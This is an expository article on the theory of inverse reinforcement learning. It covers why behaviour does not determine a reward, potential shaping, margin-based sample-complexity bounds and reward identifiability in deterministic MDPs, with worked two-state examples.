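# Classes of Markov decision processes with strong guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning

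## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward, and what a guarantee can promise

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who acts well under it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem arises when nobody can write down the reward but there is a record of someone doing the task well. Kalman posed a version of it for control engineering in 1964, economists took it up in the 1970s to recover preferences from choices, and machine-learning researchers began working on it in the late 1990s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the work in economics and machine learning together. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is a model with 360 million parameters that learned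 travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Even a perfect record of what the expert does in every state is consistent with many different rewards. This ambiguity doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants to copy the expert in the same environment, but predicting what the expert would do after the environment changes requires the reward itself. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a pattern fitted to their old decisions is a poor guide to their new ones.

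### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. At each step, a decision-maker in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities are called the transition law, and "Markov" means that they depend on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. Some MDPs stop after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and others run forever.

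An example with two states, A and B, and two actions shows most of what goes wrong. "Stay" keeps the decision-maker in her current state, and "move" takes her to the other one. Both actions always succeed. The process runs forever, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its value function v(s) is the discounted reward that it earns, on average, from state s onwards. The Q-function separates out the first step:

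Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')]

Here E[v(s')] is the average of v over the states that action a can lead to. Q therefore adds an action's immediate reward to the value of the states it can lead to, and most of the difficulty of IRL comes from this sum.

In IRL, an observer knows the states, the actions, P and γ, watches the expert, and tries to infer r. With a long enough record, the observer can accurately estimate the expert's policy by dividing the number of times the expert took action a in state s by the number of visits to s. Theorists therefore often assume the observer knows the exact policy and ask whether it determines the reward. If it does, up to a stated equivalence such as an added constant, the reward is identifiable.

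### An expert who is exactly optimal

Suppose first that the expert always takes an action with the highest Q-value. The observer then learns which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is. Even a constant reward is consistent with anything the expert does. If every action in the two-state example gives a reward of 1, every policy has value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from either state, so every policy is optimal. Russell noted in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed in this way.

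Excluding constant rewards does not help much. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does in each state and 0 for anything else makes her policy the unique best one, whatever her real motives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, allow any positive reward for her action in each state, which is slightly too general. If an expert always stays, but staying earns 1 at A and 100 at B, she would do better to leave A. In this example the smaller reward has to be at least nine tenths of the larger. That still leaves a continuum of reward functions, none of which need resemble the true one.

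### An expert who chooses by softmax

Most of the positive results in the field use a different expert, one who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of her policy. The entropy in state s is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions. It is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ fixes how much she will give up in reward for the sake of spreading her choices. Her best policy takes every action with positive probability:

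π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

This is the softmax rule. When the Q-values of two actions differ by 1, an expert with λ = 1 takes the better action 73 per cent of the time, and an expert with λ = 0.1 takes the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. As λ goes to zero, the expert's behaviour approaches exact optimality.

Her value function, which now counts the entropy as well as the reward, satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

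v(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')]

The ordinary Bellman equation has the maximum of Q(s,a) over actions on the right. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth approximation to that maximum and exceeds it by at most λ log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Since v appears on both sides, we need to show that a solution exists and is unique. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the standard argument. If the guess for the values on the right changes by at most ε in any state, the left-hand side changes by at most γε. Because γ is below 1, repeated substitution shrinks the difference between any two guesses towards zero, so exactly one solution exists.

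Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policies. Their tradition, called dynamic discrete choice, derives the same softmax formula by assuming that a person always takes the best action, but that her reward for each action includes a private shock. Because the observer cannot see the shocks, her choices look random from outside. Kang proves that the two models produce the same Q-function and the same policy when λ = 1 and the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale. In that case, they cannot be distinguished using any record of states and actions. The softmax assumption is therefore less odd than it first seems, though it is still an assumption about the shape of the noise.

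It also buys the observer a good deal. Take logarithms in the softmax rule and compare two actions a and b in the same state:

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

We can now infer from the frequencies how much better one action is than another, not merely which is best. We still cannot tell whether an action is better because it gives a higher immediate reward or because it leads to better states.

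### One free number for every state

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much that leaves open. Fix the environment, γ and λ, and let π be any policy that gives every action positive probability. Their theorem is that for every function v from states to real numbers, the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s')] + v(s)

makes π the softmax expert's optimal policy and makes v her value function, and it is the only reward that does both. The observer can pick v at will.

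The derivation takes a few lines. By the soft Bellman equation the denominator of the softmax rule is exp(v(s)/λ), so

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')] − v(s)

Solving for r gives the formula, which means that every reward behind the policy must have this form, with v the expert's value function. For the converse, start from an arbitrary v and define r by the formula. Then r(s,a) + γ E[v(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation:

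λ log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s)

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward, and since the equation has only one solution, v is the value function. The softmax rule then gives the policy π.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward has |S||A| unknown numbers. The policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, for a total of |S|(|A| − 1). This leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one per state, which are the values v(s).

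In the two-state example, let λ = 1 and suppose the expert picks each action half of the time in both states. There are four unknown rewards and two observed numbers. The logarithm of one half is −0.693. Two choices of v, written as (value at A, value at B), give these rewards:

| State and action | Next state | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | −0.693 | −0.593 |
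| A, move | B | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, stay | B | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B, move | A | −0.693 | −1.593 |

With v = (0, 0), the expert is indifferent between all actions. With v = (1, 0), her immediate reward is 0.9 higher for leaving A than for staying, but she still leaves only half of the time because staying keeps her in the more valuable state. Staying gives a reward of −0.593 and keeps her in a state with value 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so its Q-value is −0.593 + 0.9 = 0.307. Leaving gives a reward of 0.307 and leads to a state with value 0, so its Q-value is also 0.307. At B, both Q-values are −0.693. She therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and no amount of observation can distinguish them.

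As in the column for v = (0, 0), setting v to zero for any softmax expert gives the reward r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), which fits her behaviour perfectly by assuming that she has no concern for the future. Rawat and Rust warn that a perfect fit to behaviour is therefore no evidence that one has found the true reward. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly make the same assumption, because they take the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

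### Potential shaping, and who found the ambiguity first

If two rewards yield the same softmax policy, with value functions v₁ and v₂, their log π terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the difference is v(s) − γ E[v(s')], where v = v₁ − v₂. Changing a reward by an amount of this form is called potential shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied it because engineers add bonus rewards to speed up learning, and some bonuses change which behaviour is optimal. Bonuses built from a potential never do. Along any path, the discounted additions v(s₀) − γv(s₁), γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂), and so on cancel in pairs until only v(s₀) is left. The expert gets that amount whatever she does, so it cannot influence her choices.

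Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for the exactly optimal expert: potential shaping is the only additive change that keeps optimal policies optimal under every possible transition law. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) reaches the same conclusion while requiring invariance over a much smaller set of transition laws. In one fixed environment, though, changes other than shaping can also leave an exactly optimal expert's behaviour the same. Lowering the reward of an action that is strictly worse than her choice has no effect on what she does, but in the two-state example no potential produces that change in reward. For the softmax expert with a known λ, shaping is the only ambiguity. Every action has positive probability, so altering the reward of any single one changes the action frequencies.

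Economists had a closely related result nearly twenty years before Cao and colleagues, who acknowledge it. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) built on John Rust's earlier result that such models are not identified, and set out to measure the degree of underidentification. They worked with two periods, remarking that the argument extends to any finite number, and allowed any known distribution of the private shocks, not only the Gumbel. Once the discount factor, the shock distribution and the person's current and future preferences for one reference action are fixed, the data determine all her other utilities uniquely. Changing any of these gives another set of utilities that fits the data equally well. The free preferences for the reference action play the same role as the free function v in the theorem.

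Their result also shows that behaviour does not determine the discount factor γ. Every model of a far-sighted person has an observationally equivalent model of a person who considers only immediate reward. Most IRL theorems assume that γ and λ are known.

### The same behaviour here, different behaviour elsewhere

Suppose that the "move" action in the two-state example breaks, so that both actions now leave the expert where she is. She knows this, and her reward has not changed. The next state no longer depends on her action, so only the immediate reward affects her choice. Under the flat reward, she still chooses each action half of the time. Under the reward from v = (1, 0), nothing now offsets the gap of 0.9 at A, and she picks "move" 71 per cent of the time at A and "stay" 71 per cent of the time at B. The two rewards therefore lead to different behaviour in the new environment, although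 no amount of data from the old one could tell them apart.

Rawat and Rust point out that shaped versions of a reward lead to the same behaviour under the transition law used to build them but can lead to different behaviour under another. They also cite recent work in econometrics on the possibility that some counterfactual questions have a definite answer even when the reward does not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a method for checking this. It catalogues which changes to a reward leave each kind of data the same, and which leave the result of each use of the reward the same. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use when every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same. Ambiguity from shaping is therefore harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, but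 generally not if the environment will change.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The claim that "IRL works in this class of MDPs" can therefore mean several things, and readers can easily mistake a weak version for a strong one.

The most ambitious guarantee is to recover the expert's true reward up to an added constant. Adding c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) without changing the expert's behaviour, so the constant can be determined only by observing a reward or a value directly. If the expert is exactly optimal, its behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward either, since doubling all rewards leaves the same actions optimal. A softmax expert's policy determines the scale only if the observer knows λ, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a single policy in a single environment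 with two or more states is never enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

A guarantee can instead promise the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the first papers on IRL in machine learning, characterised this set for a known optimal policy. For the softmax expert, the formula with a free v describes the set completely. This promise needs no special structure, at least when the policy is known exactly, and the set keeps every reward that the data cannot rule out. But the set may be too large to be useful. In the two-state example, it includes rewards that favour moving from A by any margin one likes.

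A much weaker guarantee is that the algorithm returns some reward that makes the expert optimal. This alone is nearly worthless, since a constant reward satisfies it for the exactly optimal expert and λ log π satisfies it for the softmax expert. Algorithms of this type therefore add a rule for choosing among the candidates. One of Ng and Russell's rules picks the reward that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives. Such a rule can give a sensible reward for imitation, but the expert's behaviour does not show that the chosen reward is the expert's own.

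Sometimes, finally, there is already a candidate reward, and the promise is a test of whether it fits. Kang states the ambiguity as an if-and-only-if, which supplies such a test for the softmax expert. The candidate r fits exactly when some function v satisfies

v(s) − γ E[v(s')] = r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)

for every state and action. These are |S||A| linear equations in |S| unknowns, so most candidates fail. Try the idea that the expert simply likes B, earning 1 there and 0 at A whatever she does. The two equations for state A force both values to be 6.93, and the equation for staying at B forces v(B) to be 16.93. No v satisfies them all, and the observer can reject the idea: an expert with that reward would not toss a coin at A. Passing the test shows only that the candidate lies in the feasible set.

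### Where extra structure can come from

For the softmax expert, the only missing information is v. Any structure that determines v up to a constant also determines the reward up to a constant, since shifting v by c shifts the reward by (1 − γ)c. This structure may lie in the reward, for instance if the reward does not depend on the action or is known for one action in each state. It may also lie in how the transitions connect the states, in a known end time combined with a reward that stays the same throughout, or in observations of behaviour under the same reward but two transition laws or two discount factors. Structure can also help without removing any ambiguity, by reducing the number of observations a given guarantee requires.

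An identification result assumes that the observer knows the exact policy, and often the exact transition law, as if from unlimited data, and establishes what can be inferred about the reward. A sample-complexity result assumes that the observer has only n recorded choices, and bounds the n that suffices, or that any method needs, to come within a stated error with a stated probability. An identification result does not imply a usable sample-complexity bound. The formula for the reward contains log π(a|s), which is very sensitive to small errors when π(a|s) is near zero. If the expert takes some action once in a thousand visits to a state, and the observer has seen a hundred visits, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the action never appears in the record. Counting then gives it probability zero, and the formula gives it a reward of minus infinity.

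## Finite MDPs in which the expert's action is better by a margin

An exactly optimal expert reveals only which action is best. If the observer also has to estimate the transition law from samples, a small error can reverse the order of two actions that are nearly equally good, and a reward that fits the estimates may then make the wrong action optimal in the real environment. In this class of MDPs, the expert's action is better by a margin, so a finite sample is enough to find, with high probability, a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. That reward need not be the expert's own.

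The MDP has n states and k actions, and the reward r(s) depends only on the state. The observer knows the expert's whole policy but not the transition probabilities P, and learns about P by trying actions and recording where they lead. The observer must also try the actions the expert avoids, because their outcomes never appear in the expert's record.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Write a* for the expert's action in state s. Since r(s) is the same whatever she does, a* can beat another action a only by leading to better states. Her value function satisfies v = r + γP*v, where r and v are lists of n numbers and P* is the n × n table of transition probabilities under her policy. Solving for v gives v = (I − γP*)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* put these two facts together. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every state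 s and every other action a,

(P(·|s,a*) − P(·|s,a)) (I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here P(·|s,a) is the row of next-state probabilities for action a in state s. The condition means that the expert's next state must be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any alternative action. The expression to the left of r, written F(s,a), is again a list of n numbers and depends only on the environment and the policy. The condition F(s,a)·r ≥ 0 is linear in the reward, so linear programming can find solutions.

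In the two-state example, suppose the expert moves at A and stays at B, the rewards are 0 at A and 1 at B, and γ = 0.9. From B she earns 1 forever, so v(B) = 10. From A she earns nothing now and reaches B next, so v(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. At both states, her action leads to B and the other action leads to A, so her next state is worth 1 more than the alternative. For any rewards, v(B) − v(A) = r(B) − r(A), so F is (−1, 1) at both states.

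Some policies cannot satisfy the inequalities strictly. For example, an expert who moves at both states would need B to be worth more than A when she is at A and less than A when she is at B, so only a constant reward makes her policy optimal.

### What a near-tie does to the estimates

In the example both actions always succeed, so one trial of each action in each state is enough to learn P. Suppose instead that each action has its intended effect 51 per cent of the time and the other action's effect 49 per cent. The same expert now reaches B with probability 0.51 from either state, compared with 0.49 if she took the other action, and F shrinks to (−0.02, 0.02).

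If the observer tries each action 100 times at A, there is a little over a one-in-three chance that the alternative will seem more likely than the expert's action to lead to B. The same can happen at B. In about one case in eight, the estimates rank the actions wrongly at both states, and every non-constant reward that fits the estimates is then higher at A than at B. In the real environment, such a reward makes the opposite of the expert's policy optimal. If the estimates rank the actions wrongly at just one state, only a constant reward fits.

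### β-strict separability

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this problem geometrically. Each F(s,a) is a point in n-dimensional space. A reward defines a plane through the origin, and it satisfies the inequalities when every point lies on one side of that plane or on it. If some plane has every point strictly on one side, then some reward makes the expert's policy the unique best one. If even the best available plane touches a point, the expert's action can at best tie with another. In the remaining case, only constant rewards satisfy the inequalities. Komanduru and Honorio describe this as the case where no non-zero reward works, but constant rewards always work because the entries of each F(s,a) sum to zero.

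An infinitesimal error can tip a touching plane either way, and no finite sample protects against that. Komanduru and Honorio therefore require some room. An IRL problem is β-strictly separable if there is a reward R, with absolute values summing to 1, such that

F(s,a)·R ≥ β > 0 for every state s and every action a other than a*

The normalisation fixes the scale of the reward, which the expert's behaviour does not determine. Because it uses the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), it also ensures that if every entry of F(s,a) is off by at most ε, then F(s,a)·R is off by at most ε.

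In the reliable two-state example, the rewards (0, 1) have L1 norm 1 and a margin of 1. The rewards (0.49, 0.51) also have norm 1, but the values are 5.08 and 5.10, so the margin is 0.02. The margin vanishes as the two rewards approach each other. The problem is still separable with β = 1, because the definition requires only that some reward, not necessarily the expert's, has the margin, and (0, 1) does. Since β depends on the environment and the policy, we have to change the transitions to make the problem itself hard, as the unreliable actions did. With those actions, no reward of norm 1 has a margin above 0.02.

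### Finding a reward, and why it works

Komanduru and Honorio's algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, computes an estimate F̂ of each F, and solves a linear programme:

minimise |r(s₁)| + … + |r(sₙ)| subject to F̂(s,a)·r ≥ 1 for every s and every a other than a*

This is a form of support vector machine, a method that separates points by a plane with as wide a margin as possible. Requiring a margin of 1 instead of β is harmless because any reward with a positive margin can be scaled up until its margin is at least 1. The requirement also excludes all constant rewards, including zero.

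The proof compares the solution r̂ with the reward R in the definition. Let every entry of F̂ be within ε of the truth. Then R satisfies the estimated inequalities with a margin of at least β − ε, so R divided by β − ε is a candidate in the linear programme. Since r̂ has the smallest L1 norm of all candidates, its norm is at most 1/(β − ε). Replacing F̂ by the true F can lower F̂·r̂ by at most ε times this norm, which gives

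F(s,a)·r̂ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε)

The right-hand side is at least zero when ε ≤ β/2, so the expert's policy is then optimal for r̂ in the real environment. If ε < β/2, it is the only optimal policy.

The recovered reward r̂ can still differ from the expert's true reward. Suppose the example has a third state C, and the expert can go from any state directly to any state she chooses. If the true rewards at A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.9, she always goes to B. The linear programme returns (0, 1, 0), since that is the smallest reward for which B's value exceeds those of A and C by at least 1. This reward is perfectly consistent with her behaviour. But if B becomes unavailable, the expert will go to C, while someone relying on r̂ would have no reason to prefer C to A.

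### How many samples

Suppose that every state can follow the starting state in one step with probability at least α. Komanduru and Honorio prove that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × ((n−1)γ + 1)²/(1−γ)⁴ × log(4nk/δ)

They summarise this as O(n² log(nk)), or O((n²/β²) log(nk)) with the margin β included. Halving β therefore quadruples the data needed. The n² arises because small errors in P build up over the many steps that contribute to v.

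The summary leaves out factors that can make the bound much larger. In the proof, a single action leads from the starting state to all n states, so α is at most 1/n and adds at least one factor of n to the bound. If the observer can start in any state, α drops out, but the proof then needs the required number of observations for each state and action separately. The discount factor matters even more. With five states and the same β, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by about 70,000. The bound is also a worst case, and a particular problem may need far fewer observations. In the reliable two-state example, one trial of each action at each state is enough, but the bound requires more than five million of each, even when the observer can start in any state.

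In their 2019 experiments, Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random MDPs with five states and five actions and another 30 with seven of each, all with γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032. They sampled transitions by choosing actions at random, and counted a trial as a success if the recovered reward satisfied the true inequalities. Their method reached 100 per cent success shortly after the number of samples that the theory prescribes. Ng and Russell's linear programme, given the same estimates, succeeded far less often. It maximises the gap between the expert's action and the next best, summed over states, minus a penalty on the size of the reward. A large gap in one state can make up for no gap in another, so the solution may leave two actions tied, and a small error in the estimates can break the tie. The problems were tiny and the expert was very short-sighted. Success meant reproducing her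 policy, so the experiments did not measure whether the reward was right.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that any algorithm needs on the order of n log n samples. They build a family of two-action problems in which the expert's action leads to every state with equal probability and the other action differs from it only slightly. Each problem has a reward that works for it and for no other member of the family. With too few samples, any method picks the wrong member at least half the time.

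The lower bound of n log n is for problems whose β shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), and at that β the upper bound is of order n⁵ log(nk). Comparing n log n with n² log(nk) alone would understate the gap, because it leaves out the upper bound's dependence on β. Another version of the lower bound, of order log n/(n²β²), grows as 1/β², as the upper bound does, and the two differ by a factor of about n⁴. For seven states and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is roughly 370 samples, and (n²/β²) log(nk), without its constants, is 19 million. Komanduru and Honorio tested five IRL methods on such problems, including Bayesian and Gaussian-process ones, and all of them succeeded less than half of the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound.

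### Continuous states

A robot's position is a real number, so its state space has no finite table of probabilities. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the margin argument to states in the interval from −1 to 1, still with a finite set of actions. They write the transition density as a sum of products of fixed basis functions φ₁, φ₂, and so on, such as sines and cosines or Legendre polynomials:

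P(s'|s,a) = Σᵢⱼ φᵢ(s') Zᵢⱼ φⱼ(s)

Each action has its own table of coefficients Z. The reward becomes a weighted sum of the same functions. The inequalities keep their form, with Z in place of the transition probabilities, but they must now hold at every point of the interval.

The algorithm draws random starting states, observes where each action leads, and estimates the coefficients for the first K basis functions. It then imposes the inequalities on a grid in which no state is further than c from a grid point, and again minimises the L1 norm, this time of the reward's weights. Three conditions make this work. First, the advantage of the expert's action must not change faster than some rate ρ as the state varies, or an inequality could hold at two neighbouring grid points and fail between them. Second, the absolute values in each row of Z must sum to at most Δ, with Δ < 1/(2γ), so that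 the effects of later steps add up to something finite even when the table contains errors. Third, the coefficients beyond the first K must be small compared with the margin. If in addition β > cρ, which means that the grid is fine enough, the number of samples needed is of order

K² log(K/δ)/(β − cρ)²

for a fixed γ and Δ. This is the finite bound with the number of basis functions in place of the number of states. Smoothness determines how large K has to be. A smooth transition density changes gradually with both the old and the new state, so its high-frequency coefficients die away quickly. For sines and cosines, Dexter and colleagues bound a sixth derivative, three times in each state, and find that K grows only as the square root of 1/ε when the neglected coefficients may total ε. With a somewhat smaller Δ, the total becomes of order β⁻³ log(1/(βδ)).

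The second condition can hold only if γ is below one half when the basis is orthonormal and includes a constant function, as the Legendre polynomials do. Because probabilities sum to 1, one coefficient must then equal 1, so Δ is at least 1. Dexter and colleagues ran their main experiment outside the theorem's conditions, with γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, and the failure rate still fell with the sample size in the way the theorem predicts. So the condition may be stronger than necessary, though an experiment on random polynomial transitions can't establish that. In d dimensions, the resources needed grow exponentially with d unless the state splits into parts that evolve independently, in which case one can solve each part separately and add up the rewards.

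### Doing without a margin

An observer who wants the whole feasible reward set needs no margin, provided that the reward may depend on the action. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study MDPs that stop after H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1 that may also vary from step to step. Every feasible reward then has the form

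r(s,a) = v(s) − E[v(s')] − (a penalty of zero or more, if the expert never takes a in s)

If the estimated transitions are slightly wrong, we can keep the same v and penalties and recompute the reward. The reward changes by at most about H times the error in the transition probabilities, and after a small rescaling to keep it between −1 and 1, it is feasible for the estimated problem. Near-ties are harmless because a small adjustment to one action's reward compensates for the error. This adjustment is impossible when the reward depends only on the state, and Metelli and colleagues show that the feasible set can then change by a fixed amount however small the error is. Requiring every reward in the set to favor the expert's action by a margin causes a similar problem. They give an example in which, for any fixed error, the estimated set is empty when the horizon is long enough.

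Their guarantee is that every reward in the true set is within ε of one in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set is within ε of one in the true set. With n states and k actions (S and A in their notation), this takes on the order of H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. Any algorithm needs at least this many, and sampling every state, action and step equally often is enough up to logarithmic factors. If the transition law is the same at every step, H² replaces H³. The extra n inside the bracket arises because the estimate must be accurate for all value functions at once, and small errors spread over many next states can add up to a large error for some value function v.

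This guarantee and the one with a margin are hard to rank. The estimated set contains the true reward, at least approximately, but does not identify it. The expert may also be only nearly optimal under a reward from this set, with a loss that can grow in proportion to Hε. The guarantee with a margin provides one particular reward under which the expert is exactly optimal.

Metelli and colleagues assume that the observer can sample any action in any state on demand, as in a simulator. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) calls this far from realistic, because most applications start from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) handle such data in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*. Their bound on the number of samples needed is polynomial in the size of the MDP and in a concentrability coefficient, which is large when the policy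 used to judge the rewards often visits states and actions that are rare in the data. They average the error only over the states which that policy visits. Where data are scarce, their algorithm deliberately underestimates the reward, so that a later planner does not act on high rewards that are only estimation errors. They also prove lower bounds close to their upper bound. All of these sample requirements still grow with the number of states, which rules the approach out for very large state spaces.

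### Which tasks have a margin

A margin is plausible when there are few actions, each action has a clearly different effect, and the expert's choices all serve one goal. Reasonable candidates include a warehouse robot that picks an aisle at each junction and a machine operator who decides whether to run or repair the machine. Finely divided controls are poor candidates. If the actions are steering angles one degree apart, neighbouring angles lead to almost the same next state, so β is close to zero. If two actions have exactly the same effect and the expert uses one of them, β is zero. This happens in a grid world when the goal is in a corner and the expert stays there by pushing against one of the two walls. Merging the two actions solves this problem.

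A margin can exist even when the expert is indifferent between actions. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally good and the expert always takes the left one out of habit. There may well be a reward that makes the left route strictly better. If so, the algorithm will find such a reward and attribute to the expert a preference she does not have.

The margin β has to hold in every state, so a single state where the choice of action hardly matters makes β small. In Komanduru and Honorio's random problems, β was already about 0.003 with five states.

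Komanduru and Honorio concede that it may be hard to know in advance whether a problem is separable, but it can be checked afterwards from the data. If P is known exactly, the smallest L1 norm in the linear programme is 1/β for the largest possible β. If P is estimated, the reciprocal of the norm is within ε of that β with probability 1 − δ, for a value of ε given by the theory. If the norm of the recovered reward is well below 1/ε, the expert's policy is optimal for that reward in the real environment with at least the same probability. A norm near or above 1/ε is inconclusive, since the cause may be a small margin or too little data.

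## Deterministic MDPs whose paths do not fall into a fixed cycle

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of MDPs in which the expert's behaviour determines her actual reward up to an added constant, whereas a margin guarantees only that the observer can find some reward that fits her behaviour. The expert chooses by softmax, starts in a known state and takes a fixed number of actions. Every action has one certain outcome, and the reward r(s,a) is the same at every step. If she can get from any state to any other, a long enough horizon is sufficient to determine the reward up to a constant, unless each step takes her from one group of states to the next in a fixed rotation. In that case, part of the reward stays hidden however long the horizon is.

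### Rewards of paths and rewards of actions

A path is the sequence of state-action pairs the expert goes through, and its reward R is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. Kim and colleagues call an MDP weakly identifiable if the expert's behaviour determines the reward of every path, up to a constant shared by all paths from the same starting state. They call it strongly identifiable if her behaviour determines r(s,a) for every state and action, up to a single constant. From the path rewards alone, an observer can tell which paths she prefers, but not necessarily how much each state and action contributes to that preference. If the environment changes and new paths open up, the old path rewards may therefore not determine the rewards of the new paths.

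Weak identifiability follows from the softmax rule. Write p(τ) for the probability that the expert follows path τ. Since the start and the outcomes are certain, the only randomness in her path comes from her own choices, and the entropies of her successive choices add up, on average, to the entropy of p. With γ = 1, she is therefore choosing p to maximise

Σ p(τ) R(τ) − λ Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

This is the problem of a single softmax choice, with whole paths in place of actions, and it has the same solution. The probability p(τ) is proportional to exp(R(τ)/λ), so for any two paths

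λ log p(τ) − λ log p(τ') = R(τ) − R(τ')

The argument holds only if she can follow any path she likes. When transitions are random, she can't, and the formula can fail, as Kim and colleagues show with an example. Her policy must also be allowed to depend on the number of actions left, because with one action left she has no later actions to plan for.

Kim and colleagues keep this formula for γ below 1 by discounting the reward but not the entropy. The softmax expert in the earlier sections discounts both, and her path probabilities do not have this simple form. Weak identifiability survives all the same. In the discounted sum of λ log π along a path, the value terms cancel in pairs, as they do in potential shaping, and leave

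Σ γ^t λ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = R(τ) − v(s₀)

Here π_t is her policy at step t, and v(s₀) is her value at the start, which is the same for every path. Cao and colleagues base their finite-horizon proof on a version of this equation.

### Counting visits

To get from path rewards to the rewards of single actions, we can write each path reward as a sum of single-action rewards. With γ = 1, the path-count matrix has a row for every path and a column for every state-action pair, and each entry is the number of times the path uses the pair. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of rewards r(s,a) gives the vector of path rewards.

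In the two-state example, let the expert start at A and take two actions:

| Path | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay, move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| move, stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| move, move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are linearly independent, so the matrix has rank 4 and the four path rewards determine the four action rewards. Suppose λ = 1 and the expert follows these paths about 22, 8, 61 and 8 per cent of the time. Dividing the other three frequencies by the first and taking logarithms gives about −1, 1 and −1. If we set the reward for staying at A to 0, the second row gives −1 for moving from A. The third row then gives 2 for staying at B, and the fourth gives 0 for moving from B. The observer knows the path rewards only up to a constant c, but every path has two actions, so this constant only adds c/2 to each action's reward.

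For a single starting state and γ = 1, Kim and colleagues prove that a weakly identifiable MDP is strongly identifiable exactly when the rank equals the number of state-action pairs. If the rank is lower, some change to the rewards leaves every path reward unchanged. That change cannot be a constant, because adding a constant would alter every path reward. For γ below 1, the same reasoning works with discounted counts.

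The matrix is useful for explaining the problem but impractical for large MDPs. With four actions and 20 steps, it has about a trillion rows. Kim and colleagues therefore look for properties of the environment that guarantee full rank.

### Coverable graphs

Their domain graph has a vertex for each state-action pair and an edge wherever one pair can directly follow another. In the example, "A, stay" has edges to itself and "A, move", and "A, move" has edges to "B, stay" and "B, move". The graph is strongly connected if every vertex has a path to every other. It is t-coverable if, from some vertex at the starting state, the expert can reach every vertex in exactly t steps, and coverable if this holds for some t. From "A, stay" she can reach two vertices in one step and all four in two steps, so the example is 2-coverable.

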